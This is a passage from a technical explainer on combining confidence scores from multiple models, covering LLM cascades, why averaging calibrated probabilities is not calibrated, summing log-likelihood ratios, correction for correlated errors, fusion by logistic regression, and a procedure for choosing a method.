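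*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) calibrates each language model, then uses a copula to describe how the scores of neighbouring models vary together. A copula is a function that describes the dependence between two quantities separately from the distribution of each. This helps predict the effect of a set of thresholds, but it does not make the scores jointly calibrated. In the example of easy and hard inputs, Model 1's score never changes, so it is independent of Model 2's score. Joint calibration fails because Model 2's score is related to whether Model 1 is correct, and a model of the scores alone cannot represent that relationship.

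Another way to reduce computation is to compute confidence before a model has finished. Gitman and colleagues trained recognisers so that the fourth of their 18 encoder layers also gave a usable confidence score. Selection accuracy on CORAAL was 91.6% with this layer and 94.1% with the last one. A system could run the first four layers of every recogniser and the remaining layers of only the selected one, but the recognisers need extra training.

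### Averaging probabilities

If several models give probabilities for the same statement, such as "this picture shows a cat", an application can combine them instead of choosing one, most simply by averaging. But Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts, all with positive weights, is never calibrated.

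Suppose half of the pictures show cats, and two calibrated models each give "cat" a probability of 0.8 or 0.2. Their evidence is independent, in the sense that among cat pictures, and also among the others, one model's score tells nothing about the other's:

| Scores of the two models | Share of pictures | Average | True probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
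| 0.8 and 0.2 | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

If two models each give "cat" a probability of 0.80 based on independent evidence, the average of their outputs is also 0.80. That average is too close to the base rate, because two independent pieces of evidence for "cat" are stronger than one.

The general result has a short proof for two models. Let $Y$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be calibrated probabilities, and let $q=wp_1+(1-w)p_2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. Calibration implies $E[Yp_1]=E[p_1^2]$, and likewise for $p_2$. If $q$ were also calibrated, $E[Yq]$ would equal $E[q^2]$, so

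$$E[q^2]=w\,E[p_1^2]+(1-w)\,E[p_2^2]$$

But squaring $q$ gives

$$q^2=w\,p_1^2+(1-w)\,p_2^2-w(1-w)(p_1-p_2)^2$$

Both equations can hold only if the average of $(p_1-p_2)^2$ is zero, which means that the two models always give the same probability.

The remedy is to calibrate the average. Ranjan and Gneiting pass it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that control its shape. With both parameters equal to 3, the function is $x^3(10-15x+6x^2)$. It maps 0.8 to 0.94, 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.06, which are the values needed in the example. Platt scaling on the logit of the average would also work here.

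Calibrating each model first is still worthwhile because it stops an overconfident model from dominating the average. Averaging raw scores from overconfident networks can sometimes give calibrated results, when the pull of averaging towards the base rate happens to cancel the overconfidence. That balance can change when a model is added or replaced.

### Adding log-likelihood ratios

If the models' evidence is independent, Bayes' rule gives the combined probability directly. The log odds are

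$$\log\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}=\log(\text{base odds})+\sum_k \lambda_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the log-likelihood ratio from model $k$. In the cat example, the base odds are 1 and a score of 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 4. Two such scores give odds of 16, or a probability of 0.94. Adding the models' log odds instead would count the base rate once for each model. At a base rate of 90%, for example, that would multiply the odds by an extra factor of 9 for every model after the first.

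*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) uses the same principle to combine an image classifier with a person who gives only a label. The method multiplies the classifier's calibrated probability for each class by the probability that the person would give that label to an image of that class. In one example, the person mistook a bear for a dog, while the classifier gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78. The combined probability of "bear" was 0.74, so the combined prediction was still correct.

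On one set of small pictures, the person alone was wrong 4.6% of the time, the classifier alone 6.1%, and the combination 2.9%. On a set of distorted photographs, the error rates were 10.0% for the person, 11.1% for the classifier and 6.6% for the combination. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence between the person's labels and the classifier's probabilities on these pictures, after accounting for the true class. Two neural networks trained on similar data are likely to share more errors than a person and a network are.

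Shared errors make the sum too extreme, because it counts the same evidence more than once. If the second model is an exact copy of the first, two scores of 0.8 still mean 0.8, but the sum gives 0.94. Five copies would give 0.999. When the log-likelihood ratios follow the Gaussian curves described by van Leeuwen and Brümmer, with the same equal error rate for both models, the correction is simple. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the correct combined value is

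$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{1+\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | Weight of each model | Combined probability from two scores of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

Scores are added when the models are independent and averaged when they are identical, but most real pairs fall somewhere in between. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) measured how much models' errors overlap by comparing twelve language models on a set of medical questions. A statistical model of correlated errors closely matched how often each of the 66 pairs failed together and how often several models failed on the same question.

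Logistic regression can learn suitable weights from labelled data. In *Fusion of heterogeneous speaker recognition systems in the STBU submission*, Brümmer, Burget and colleagues combined ten speaker recognisers this way for a 2006 evaluation. The combined score was a constant plus a weighted sum of the ten scores, with the weights fitted to make it a calibrated log-likelihood ratio. On English recordings, the combination had an equal error rate of 2.32%, compared with 3.44% for the best single system. Leaving out any of the ten recognisers made the results noticeably worse, even though several of them were very similar.

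Fitted weights can be negative. If a weak model shares most of its errors with a strong one, its score mainly shows how much of the strong model's score is due to those shared errors, so subtracting a fraction of the weak model's score can help. A negative weight is therefore not always a sign of a bad fit, though it may be when there is little data.

Two details of the procedure also apply to other systems. The team fitted the weights to 2005 recordings that none of the recognisers had used for training. When a recogniser could not score a recording, the team substituted a log-likelihood ratio of zero, which counts as no evidence either way. This substitution works only if each recogniser's scores are calibrated first.

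Combining recognisers had improved discrimination, but the combined scores were somewhat less well calibrated on new data. Over all the 2006 trials, the loss that van Leeuwen and Brümmer also used was 0.198, and the best increasing map of the scores could have lowered it to 0.152. Adding a curve that limited extreme scores, also fitted in advance, reduced the loss to 0.188, which left most of the calibration error in place.

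### How to choose a method

The following procedure starts with the simplest option and adds complexity only when measurements support it.

1. Choose one unit and one rule for correctness, and run all the models on the same labelled inputs. Divide the inputs into three parts, for fitting, choosing a method and final testing. Keep each speaker or source within one part.
2. Fit a separate calibration map for each model on the fitting part. On the second part, measure each model's accuracy, NCE and calibration loss. The most accurate single model is the one to beat.
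3. If the models produce different outputs, such as transcripts or free-text answers, try highest-confidence selection on the second part. Record how often it chooses each model, and compare the average selected score with the accuracy of the selected outputs. An average score of 0.85 with an accuracy of 75%, as in the example of easy and hard inputs, means that the scores are not jointly calibrated or that the maps are inaccurate.
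4. If selection promises too much or does worse than the best model, fit maps that use all the scores and, where possible, whether the outputs agree. Count the inputs on which exactly one model is right before doing this. If there are only a few dozen, use the best single model or several runs of it.
5. If the models give probabilities for the same statement, try both a calibrated average and a weighted sum of log-likelihood ratios. Use an unweighted sum only if tests on labelled data show that the errors are nearly independent.
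6. If running every model costs too much, build a cascade. Group inputs by the cheap model's score, measure both models' accuracy in each group, and use the expensive model where the gain is worth its cost.
7. Fit a final map to the combined or selected scores if the application uses a threshold, using labelled inputs from outside the test part.
8. Compare the chosen method with the best single model on the test part, input by input. If it corrects 60 of 1,000 outputs and spoils 40, the gain is two percentage points with a standard error of about one, so more labelled inputs are needed before relying on it.
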